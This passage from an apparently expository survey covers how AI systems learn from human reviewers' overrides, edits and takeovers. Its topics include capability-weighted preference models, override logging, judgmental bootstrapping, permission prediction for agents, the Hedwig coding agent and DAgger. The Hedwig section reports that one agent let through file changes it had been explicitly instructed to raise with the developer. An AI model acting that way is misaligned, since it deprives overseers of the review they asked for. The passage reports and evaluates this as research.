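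The translator's loan was a context override. Reviewer 6 granted it because of a publishing contract that the model had no field for, so the remedy is to add the field. A learner that wrongly treated her decision as a judgement override would raise the value it assigns to lending to everyone with an 11% risk of default.

Reviewers rarely label their overrides by type, so Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that estimates the probability of each type. It uses what the reviewer did instead, the reviewer's past overrides, other reviewers' responses, and any reason given. A small change to a dose suggests context or judgement, while replacing the whole plan suggests protocol or capability. The comparison with other reviewers is riskier. If 85% of highly capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, the classifier treats lack of skill as a more likely explanation,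 even if that clinician has spotted an error the others missed.

### Weighting overrides by capability

To learn from judgement overrides, Singh and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options:

$$P(\text{override}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[V(a') - V(r)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $r$ is the recommendation, $a'$ the reviewer's alternative, and $V$ the value of each for this patient. The reviewer's capability $\kappa$ runs from 0 to 1 and applies to one field of work, such as heart failure drugs. Capability determines $\beta$, which measures how closely the reviewer's choices follow these values. Singh and colleagues use $\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$ with both constants positive, so $\beta$ rises with capability.

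If the alternative is better by 1, a reviewer with $\beta = 0.5$ overrides 62% of the time and one with $\beta = 3$ does so 95% of the time. A learner applies the formula in reverse to infer the values from the override. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the alternative being better by 1 and worse by 1. After one override, the probability it assigns to the alternative being better should rise to 62% if the reviewer has $\beta = 0.5$ and to 95% if the reviewer has $\beta = 3$. Six independent overrides by reviewers with $\beta = 0.5$ provide as much evidence as one by a reviewer with $\beta = 3$.

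The values also depend on how the clinic earns money. A clinic that bills for each visit gains from a referral, while one paid for controlling the disease loses time. Singh and colleagues include the payment contract in $V$ because a learner without it could mistake a billing habit for medical judgement.

Singh and colleagues describe their framework as the first, to their knowledge, to separate a reviewer's competence from preference in this kind of learning. That claim is somewhat overstated. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, already used $\beta$ for how rationally a person chooses, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says annotators are commonly given separate $\beta$ values for reliability or expertise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) traces the link between $\beta$ and expertise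 to Daniels-Koch and Freedman in 2022. Singh and colleagues mainly add a capability that varies by field and over time, and a plan for estimating it from the overrides.

### When most reviewers override good advice

Suppose 35 of 50 doctors override the recommendation to start the heart failure drug because they doubt their own skill. A learner that gives every doctor equal weight will rank referral above the drug, and the system will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It is hard to undo because doctors can no longer accept or override the recommendation.

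The formula cannot explain this case by itself. If the drug is better by 1, the difference in brackets is −1, and the chance of an override is 5% at $\beta = 3$ and 38% at $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the chance approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Even if all 50 doctors tossed coins, 35 or more overrides would occur only about once in 300 trials. Unreliability alone therefore does not explain why doctors reject good advice 70% of the time, and something else must be pushing them towards referral. Clinician C poses the opposite problem. Under this formula, a reviewer who pays no attention would accept half of all recommendations, but she accepts 95%.

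Singh and colleagues still expect the weights to favor the drug. They give the 35 doctors a capability of about 0.2. If the other 15 have a capability of 1, and $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = 2.5$, then each override has a weight of 1 and each approval a weight of 3, so the approvals outweigh the overrides by 45 to 35. With $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.5$, the weights are 1.1 and 1.5, and the overrides outweigh the approvals by 38.5 to 22.5. Getting the right answer therefore depends on the chosen constants and on knowing beforehand which doctors are capable.

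A separate capability model is supposed to supply that knowledge. Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the values fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well those values predict the clinician's decisions. It then holds the capabilities fixed and re-estimates the values, giving capable clinicians more weight. Overrides that the classifier attributes to a lack of skill count fully towards the capability estimate but only partly towards the drug's value. If this works, clinician B's referral lowers the estimate of his skill and leaves the drug's value almost unchanged. The system then keeps recommending the drug to him and adds a dosing schedule and a note that his patient's kidney function and potassium are within range.

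This keeps misleading overrides from affecting the values, but it doesn't explain them. The capability model uses the same kind of formula, with the same ceiling of one half. A fuller model would include the difficulty of acting on the advice, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the drug's value when the doctor has never prescribed it. With $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of about 1.85, the chance of an override would be 70% even if the drug had an advantage of 1 before the penalty.

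*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) describes two other ways past the ceiling, both from research on paid online annotators. In the older model, CrowdBT, each worker reverses their answers with some probability. To reach 70% overrides with a value gap of 1, the doctors would have to reverse 93% of their answers, as if they were deliberately choosing the worse option. In the newer model, factorBT, a worker sometimes compares the two items and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left of the screen. For a doctor, the feature could be never having started a patient on the drug. If the doctors weighed the options in a quarter of cases and reacted to the unfamiliar drug in the rest, refusing it in 84% of those, they would override 70% of the time. This description fits clinician B much better.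 FactorBT produced more accurate rankings than earlier models on real annotation data, but Bugakova and colleagues did not test it on professional reviewers.

The alternating procedure can also settle on the wrong answer. If it starts with equal weights, the 35 overrides outweigh the 15 approvals, and the first set of values favours referral. Those values predict the 35 doctors' decisions well, so the program rates these doctors as capable and discounts the other 15, which strengthens the error in the next round. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose basing the starting weights on credentials and experience, then rejecting any finished model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires evidence that the actions caused the outcomes.

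More data of the same kind would not remove the need for such outside evidence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person makes decisions. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the opposite values fit the behaviour about as simply. In the heart failure case, the clicks would be the same whether the drug is right and 35 doctors lack the skill to start it, or referral is right and 15 doctors accept recommendations too readily.

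Credentials may be a weak substitute for outcomes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to predict which annotators would be inconsistent from their demographic, psychological and behavioural traits, and largely failed. Inconsistency depended on the combination of annotator and subject. Ten years of treating heart failure is presumably more informative about a doctor than those traits are about an annotator, but nobody has shown how much weight this formula should give that experience.

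No one has yet shown that the whole framework works. It came out of a single deployment, and Singh and colleagues write that validation of its predictions is under way. The example of the 35 doctors is hypothetical. Suppression bias is a plausible danger wherever good advice is hard to carry out, but its size in real systems is unknown.

### Why an edit is more informative than a rejection

Suppose the lender's system recommends a loan of €12,000 and the reviewer rejects it. Her rejection shows that she preferred no loan to that loan. If she instead changes the amount to €8,000, her decision provides much more information. Assuming she could pick any multiple of €1,000 up to €12,000, it shows that she preferred €8,000 to twelve other options, including no loan.

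Jeon and colleagues make this point about robots. Someone who switches a robot off has shown only that stopping is better than letting it continue, whereas someone who pushes its arm to a new position has chosen that push over every other possible push. The inference depends on the options the person had, which a learner may guess wrongly. If the person could also have pushed the arm, switching the robot off suggests that no correction seemed good enough. Similarly, a reviewer who could have reduced the loan but refused it has given evidence against smaller loans too.

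Singh and colleagues add that an edit shows how far off the recommendation was and in which direction. A small change suggests that the recommendation was nearly right. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI advice, found that they often adapted plans that were more aggressive than their usual practice. When offered a second drug to raise a patient's blood pressure, one clinician preferred to wait and see how the patient responded to fluids. Direction is easiest to define for quantities such as doses and loan amounts, but it has no obvious definition when an edit replaces a drug with a referral.

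An edit is not always the reviewer's ideal answer, though. People correct the worst fault and move on. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared two ways of learning from edited drafts. The first trains the model to copy the edited version. The second trains it only to prefer the edited version to the original, which leaves room for something better still. A language model played the user, and either fixed everything it disliked or fixed only some of it. After training, Misra and colleagues measured how much editing a thorough user still had to do, as a share of the draft's length. These are the results for summaries:

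| Training method | Trained on complete edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying the edits helped when they were complete but hardly at all when they were partial. Learning only the preference helped a little with partial edits but made results worse with complete ones. Combining the two methods worked far better than either alone on summaries, but the preference method alone did best on emails. A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly the reviewers edit has good reason to try several methods.

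It also helps to know which part of a draft the reviewer objected to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked and to explain why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each step became a separate comparison. Training on these comparisons worked better than training on choices between two whole answers or on comparisons with a full rewrite.

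### Recording edits and intent

The kidney alert let doctors override it and state that they would order a different dose. Eleven doctors did this, but the log had no category for edits, so the software counted their responses as ordinary overrides.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and AI agents share. It has separate events for approving, rejecting, overriding, abstaining and escalating. An override means that the person approves a changed version, and its record should contain the agent's original, an itemised list of changes, the final version, the reviewer, the reason, tags and any policy that applied. A rejection can carry a category such as "false positive". An abstention records that the reviewer explicitly declined to decide, so that it isn't later confused with a missing response.

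CHAP also has an optional mark, `intent_preserved`, for whether the reviewer kept the agent's underlying decision. In one of the protocol's examples, a claims reviewer keeps a decision on insurance cover but explains it better, so the mark is "true". In another, a law firm's partner raises a liability cap from 12 to 24 months of fees, so the mark is "false". Many edits marked "true" suggest that the agent decides well but communicates badly, and many marked "false" suggest that its decisions are wrong, which needs a different fix.

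The mark is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever sets it, and CHAP doesn't define it strictly. In another of the protocol's examples, a reviewer softens the tone of a message to a customer and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. This edit is marked "true", although telling the customer about a possible credit looks like a new decision. The mark also doesn't separate judgement from capability, since Clinician B's referral and a referral by an expert who thought the drug dangerous would both be marked "false". Shahid and colleagues themselves warn against treating overrides as automatic ground truth.

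### What the log has to capture

A field for override reasons doesn't guarantee useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7% of them the doctor had selected no reason, and in another 43.3% the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Fewer than 0.5% had any free text, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Pharmacists who checked 307 overrides against the patients' files judged 79% of them appropriate, so most of the doctors seem to have had good reasons that the log didn't record.

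A log that keeps the distinctions in this section needs several things beyond the basic fields of a review record:

| Cases that look alike in a simple log | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| The reviewer refused, or agreed and acted later | A link to the reviewer's next actions on the same case |
| An approval took effect, or the reviewer abandoned it | The final status of the order or payment |
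| The reviewer wanted no loan, or had no way to offer a smaller one | The options on the screen at the time |
| The reviewer improved the wording, or changed the decision | The original, the edited version and a mark for intent |
| The reviewer disagreed, or felt unable to act | A specific reason, and the reviewer's experience with such cases |
| The reviewer declined to decide, or never answered | Separate codes for abstention and time-out |

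Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of extra input per recommendation is too much for clinicians who handle dozens an hour. They recommend asking for one or two clicks and having software collect the rest, starting with the first patient because adding this later is much harder. For the lender, a workable menu might be "I have other information", "I disagree", "not now", "our rules require this" and "I'd rather a colleague handled it". These options correspond to the five types, and a reviewer could pick one in a couple of seconds.

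Reviewers may not use the last option honestly. Singh and colleagues also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians lack skill in which fields. A nurse practitioner who knows about the dashboard has a reason to click "I disagree" when his real reason is that he has never done this before. The learner would then treat his self-doubt as evidence against the drug.

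## Predicting the reviewer's decision on single cases

The simplest learned reviewer is a behaviour clone that takes one file at a time and predicts what the reviewer would decide. This method suits loan files, scans and permission requests because a decision on one hardly affects the next, whereas a driver's takeover changes the situations that follow. Psychologists studied the idea decades before there were AI systems to review, under the name judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method). They found that a crude model of an expert's judgments often predicts outcomes better than the expert does.

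### Copies that did better than their experts

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The diagnosis on file, psychotic or neurotic, served as ground truth. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, chose this task because clinicians believed it required reading the scores as a pattern, so a formula that only adds them up should do badly.

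Goldberg fitted such a formula to each psychologist. He used linear regression to weight the scales so that their weighted sum came as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the formula's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to.

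The advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% of the models were still more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. With only 86 patients to fit them to, 72% were. The lender's reviewers each decide about 100 files, which is a similar amount of data, although a rating on an 11-step scale carries more information than an approval or an override.

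Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a 1971 study of the committee that admitted psychology students to the University of Oregon. Faculty members later rated how well 111 of these students had done. The committee's ratings at admission had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, and the predictions of a linear model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. But the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 students to calculate the 0.19. With so few students, 0.19 is barely distinguishable from zero, so the study is weak evidence by itself.

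Later reviews supply the numbers it lacks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for the people and 0.64 for models of them. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 35 studies of realistic tasks, leaving out any in which the judges received feedback. The models were again more accurate, and their advantage was larger when accuracy was measured against an objective outcome than against a test score or another person's opinion. They found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the subject area or the judges' expertise. But models of general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant did slightly worse than the doctors, and so did models of managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed.

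### The lens model equation

It seems odd that a copy could be more accurate than the original when it has learned from nothing else. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s, makes sense of it by treating the expert's judgement and the truth as two functions of the same cues, here the 11 scores. Fit one linear formula to the truth and another to the expert's judgements, and the expert's accuracy $r_a$ is

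$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert picks up something true that a linear formula misses.

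A linear model of the expert follows its own formula perfectly, which makes $R_s$ equal to 1 and removes the second term. Its accuracy is therefore $G R_e$, and its advantage over the expert is

$$G R_e\,(1-R_s) \;-\; C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The model gains by dropping everything in the judgements that the formula can't explain, including the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction, but it also loses whatever was valid in that remainder. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, which leaves the small advantage he observed.

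Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average scored only 0.33. Averaging had cancelled most of the random error, so a model had little left to remove. If the lender could afford to have several reviewers decide every file, it would probably gain more from that than from modelling one of them.

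Systematic errors, however, lower $G$, and the copy has the same $G$ as the expert. Reviewer 3 distrusts freelance income, so the regression gives it a negative weight. The copy then applies that weight to every file, including those where reviewer 3 would have made an exception.

Researchers usually call $R_s$ "consistency", which is slightly misleading. An expert who always follows the same complicated rule also has an $R_s$ below 1, because a weighted sum can't express the rule. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could learn the rule, but it could also memorise the expert's slips in the training files. The old models worked well partly because they were too simple to memorise those slips.

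### How much of the expert is in the copy

Dawes at first believed that experts apply valid principles unreliably and that the model extracts those principles. He withdrew this view in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong". At his request, an assistant had built 10,000 linear models with random weights for each data set. The models used human knowledge only for the direction of each cue, for instance that better test scores should count in an applicant's favour. The table gives their average accuracy alongside the other results.

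| Prediction | Expert | Model of the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Model fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

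Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights beat both. So the experts were useful because they knew which cues to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Their weighting of the cues added little or nothing. A copy that outperforms its expert may therefore contain very little of that expert's judgement, and its higher accuracy doesn't prove that it has captured how the expert thinks.

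The last column shows that where a developer has enough outcome data, a model trained on it usually does better than a model that copies any person's decisions. Equal weights did better than the outcome-trained model in three of the four rows because there were too few cases to estimate good weights.

The study in this literature closest to the lender's problem is Robert Libby's from 1976, which Dawes describes as the one published exception. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. On average the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg then noticed that a few extreme values dominated many of the ratios. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' decisions had not changed, so the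 result depended on how the inputs were coded. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

All these experts worked from the same numbers as the model. Dawes pointed out in 1972 that this leaves out anything a clinician can learn only in person. Reviewer 6 granted the translator's loan because of a phone call, and no weighting of tax returns and debts can reproduce the effect of that call. The bootstrapping results are therefore evidence about judgement overrides, and they give no reason to expect a model to copy context overrides well.

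### Measuring imitation

Goldberg compared his models with the truth. How closely a model imitates a reviewer is a separate question, and the agreement rate answers it badly because approvals are so common. Two further measures concentrate on the overrides:

- Override recall is the share of the reviewers' overrides that the learned reviewer reproduces.
- Override precision is the share of the learned reviewer's own overrides that the human reviewer also made.

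Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, combines both kinds of error in one number. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ the rate at which two parties would agree if each overrode equally often but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are three possible copies of the lender's reviewers, who approved 900 deferred files and overrode 100.

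| Copy | Overrides reproduced | Approvals turned into overrides | Agreement rate | Override recall | Override precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Overrides rarely | 30 | 10 | 92% | 30% | 75% | 0.39 |
| Overrides readily | 60 | 60 | 90% | 60% | 50% | 0.49 |

The copy that overrides readily has the same agreement rate as the one that does nothing. Compared with the copy in the middle row, it catches 30 more of the cases that a human would have corrected but makes 50 more unwanted corrections. Whether it is better than that copy depends on how bad a missed correction is relative to an unwanted one.

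A developer can also easily compute kappa on the wrong labels. Suppose the system recommended granting half of the 1,000 loans and the reviewers overrode 50 recommendations of each kind. If the developer compares "grant" and "decline" instead of "approve" and "override", the copy that always follows the system gets a high kappa of 0.8, although it only repeats the recommendation from its input. When reviewers can edit recommendations, the developer also has to decide what counts as a match, for instance whether a copy that cuts a loan to €8,500 matches a reviewer who cut it to €8,000.

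Perfect agreement isn't a sensible target either. Suppose reviewer 6 reaches her usual decision on 95% of files and slips on the rest. If she saw the same two-way choices again, she would repeat about 90% of her decisions. A copy that always gives her usual decision would agree with her 95% of the time, which is more often than she agrees with herself. A copy that scored 100% would have to predict her slips, and the most likely explanation would be that someone had tested it on its training files.

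### Predicting data permissions

An AI assistant that books flights may need the user's passport number, home address and calendar, but a user who had to approve every item would soon give up on it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict users' permission decisions. They recruited 205 people in the US and had them train an imaginary assistant on a website built for the study. Each participant went through 20 scenarios in areas such as travel, health and finance. For every piece of data that a tool requested, they could answer "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

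The prediction model has two parts. The first is in-context learning, in which a language model gets examples in its prompt but no further training. OpenAI's o3-mini received each person's age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy and earlier decisions, then predicted the next decision and gave a confidence score. The second is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answer from those of people who gave similar answers before. Wu and colleagues added the most reliable predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt as extra examples. These covered 35% of requests, and adding the less reliable ones made the results worse.

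On questions held back from training, the combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. The language model alone scored 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so combining them helped only a little. Permissions were common enough that always predicting permission would have been correct 69.3% of the time (5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions).

Treating a refusal as an override of the agent's request gives a better picture of the model's performance. The published error rates imply that the model reproduced about 85% of the refusals, that about 72% of the refusals it predicted actually occurred, and that its kappa was about 0.67. By any of these measures, it had learned a good deal about the participants.

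The same analysis changes the assessment of the model that had only personal details and no history. Its 66.9% accuracy is lower than that of always saying yes, but it reproduced 69% of the refusals, and its kappa was about 0.31, compared with zero for always saying yes. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% once it had seen a person's decisions on one to four queries.

A confidence threshold makes the model more accurate by limiting it to fewer requests. At the strictest setting reported, it was right 94.4% of the time but answered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide about 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave 741 to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at its own strictest setting, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. However, collaborative filtering alone cannot make predictions for a type of data it has never encountered.

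The average accuracy hides users whose decisions the model predicted poorly. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of decisions for one user. That person shared freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks and mostly refused for shopping, finance and social ones, so examples from one group misled the model about the other. The model also refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had allowed.

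Two features of the study make the task easier than a real assistant's would be. Wu and colleagues tested only the "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave for fewer than half of the requests on average. Participants wanted to be asked again about the rest, which are presumably harder to predict. The decisions were also hypothetical, so no personal data was shared.

A model that copied the participants perfectly would also have copied their mistakes. Some requests were for data the task didn't need, and when participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Bootstrapping preserves systematic errors like this one, so an assistant trained on these participants' decisions would overshare on their behalf.

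### Learning after every click

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns while the developer uses it, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on a finished set of answers. Whenever the agent proposes to change a file, a logistic regression uses 13 features to estimate how acceptable the change is. The features include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches anything security-related, the language model's stated confidence, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes.

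With $x$ for the features and $w$ for their weights, the score is $s = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. When the developer decides, with $d = 1$ for an approval and $d = 0$ for a denial, the standard update for this kind of model is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(d - s)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Surprising decisions move the weights most. If the score was 0.7, an approval produces an error of 0.3 and a denial one of −0.7, so the denial has more than twice the effect. The weights start from values based on the designers' own assumptions, and Hedwig stores them separately for each code repository.

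Fixed prohibitions come first, such as never writing to a certain folder. After that, the score leads to one of three outcomes. In the walkthrough that Shukla and colleagues provide, these are the cut-offs:

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The change goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end of the session |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The change goes ahead, with a flag so that the developer can inspect it afterwards |
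| Below 0.20 | The agent stops and asks |

The middle band is very wide. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance of approval, a change that the developer would reject three times out of four still goes ahead. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 20% makes sense only if a wrong action is at most 1.25 times as bad as asking. That may be true of an edit that someone can spot in the summary and undo. The threshold is hard to defend for other changes, and Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account. Separate checkpoints, such as those on multi-file plans, catch some of these changes.

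Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two synthetic developers. The cautious one had denied every change to interfaces, data models and configuration, while the permissive one had approved 19 of 20 changes. Hedwig trained on 20 invented decisions from each, replayed three times, and then did two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in all. For comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the same tasks with the developer's preferences written out as instructions. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see beforehand. It chose four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

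| Agent and developer | Times it asked | Needed questions it asked | Unneeded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | none needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | none needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, both agents agreed with the judge on 9 of the 11 changes (82%). Hedwig's two errors each took a few seconds of the developer's time, while Claude Code let through two changes that it had been explicitly instructed to raise. This difference shows up in recall, which was 100% for Hedwig and 50% for Claude Code, but not in the agreement rate.

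This is only a demonstration, as Shukla and colleagues say. Each condition ran once, no real developer took part, and the four unneeded questions suggest that the built-in caution outweighed the permissive developer's history. According to the paper's key, an increase in a feature's weight makes automatic approval more likely. But the weight on risky types of change went up for the cautious developer and down for the permissive one, the opposite of what each would want. The signs in the key may be reversed.

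In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which is another reason not to treat every approval as a sign of trust. They also recommend letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. In Hedwig, a denial lowers the score of similar future changes, even if the developer objected only to the timing.

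### Silent trials

Both systems were tested on prepared data. A silent trial is a more demanding check that a company can run before it lets a learned reviewer decide anything. The learned reviewer receives each new case at the same time as the human reviewer and records a decision that nobody sees or acts on at the time. The human decides as usual, and the developer compares the two sets of decisions afterwards.

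The main advantage of a silent trial over a test on old records is that the copy of the reviewer can use only the information available when it has to decide. Suppose the lender's database has a field for "contract income", and reviewer 6 filled it in after her phone call to the translator. In a test on old records, the field is already complete, so the copy can use it to "predict" her override. In a silent trial, the field is still empty when the copy has to decide, and the apparent skill disappears. New records also reflect current applicants and the current version of the lender's model, which may make different errors from the version the reviewers used to correct.

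For the comparison to be fair, the developer has to freeze the learned reviewer for the whole trial and hide its answers from the staff, who might otherwise start to follow them. The trial must also be long enough to include a useful number of overrides. If the lender's learned reviewer reproduced 12 of 20 overrides, its true override recall could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Reviewers override one deferred file in ten, so collecting 100 overrides takes 1,000 deferred files.

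Disagreements are the most useful result of the trial, because some of them will be the reviewer's mistakes rather than the copy's. The copy that overrides readily would disagree with the reviewers on 100 of 1,000 files. At twenty minutes each, an experienced colleague could decide those 100 again in about 33 hours, without knowing which answers were the copy's. If the colleague mostly sides with the copy, the copy has probably removed some of the reviewers' random error, as Goldberg's models did. The colleague should also check some files on which the copy and the reviewers agreed, since a bias that the copy learned from the reviewers would not produce disagreements.

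## Learning from takeovers in tasks that unfold over time

A silent trial reveals much less about a model that steers a car than about one that decides loans. While a person drives, the car stays near the middle of the lane, so the trial tests the model only there. Once the model steers, each small error changes what the camera records next. Within seconds the car may be at the edge of the road, at an angle that appears in none of the recordings.

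*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a cloned policy (a model that picks an action in each situation) errs in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations the person demonstrated. Over $T$ separate loan files, it would make $T\epsilon$ errors on average. In driving, one error can lead to unfamiliar situations where the policy gets every later step wrong, so the total can grow with $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy steers five times a second and slips once in 1,000 steps, in this worst case it would average about 5 wrong steps in a 20-second drive and 19 in a 40-second one, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if errors didn't affect later steps.

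More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem. Ross and colleagues cloned a human player's steering in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. The clone kept falling off however many laps they added to its training data, because the laps were all similar and taught it little about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a clone of a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had not learned to get past one right in front of it.

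### DAgger and its human-gated version

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the person's advice in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. The person performs the task, and the developer clones a first policy from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task and records every situation it reaches.
3. The person gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
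4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

In early rounds, the person's action can also replace the policy's at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in hopeless situations. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

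In theory, DAgger's extra errors grow with $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most errors a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and a drive twice as long has about twice as many errors. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when the expert can't recover, and DAgger then loses its advantage over cloning.

DAgger is awkward to use with real drivers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car ignores their steering, or control switches back and forth at random, they notice a lag and overcorrect, and the policy learns from those overcorrections. Letting a half-trained policy control a real car is also dangerous.

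In the human-gated version, the policy drives until the reviewer judges that the car is in an unsafe position. The reviewer then takes over, steers the car back to safety without interruption, and returns control with a button. The developer adds only the steps during takeovers to the training set and retrains the policy after each round. This method works only where a person can spot danger and react in time.

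Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Human drivers supplied the data in simulation and in a real car with simulated obstacles. In the real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

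The system also used the takeovers to estimate where it was likely to fail. Its policy consisted of several neural networks, and the disagreement among their outputs served as a measure of doubt. The system logged the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, drives that began above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of those that began below it. This threshold comes from the moments when a person chose to step in, rather than from the penalties assigned to errors and reviews, as in Chow's rule for deferral.

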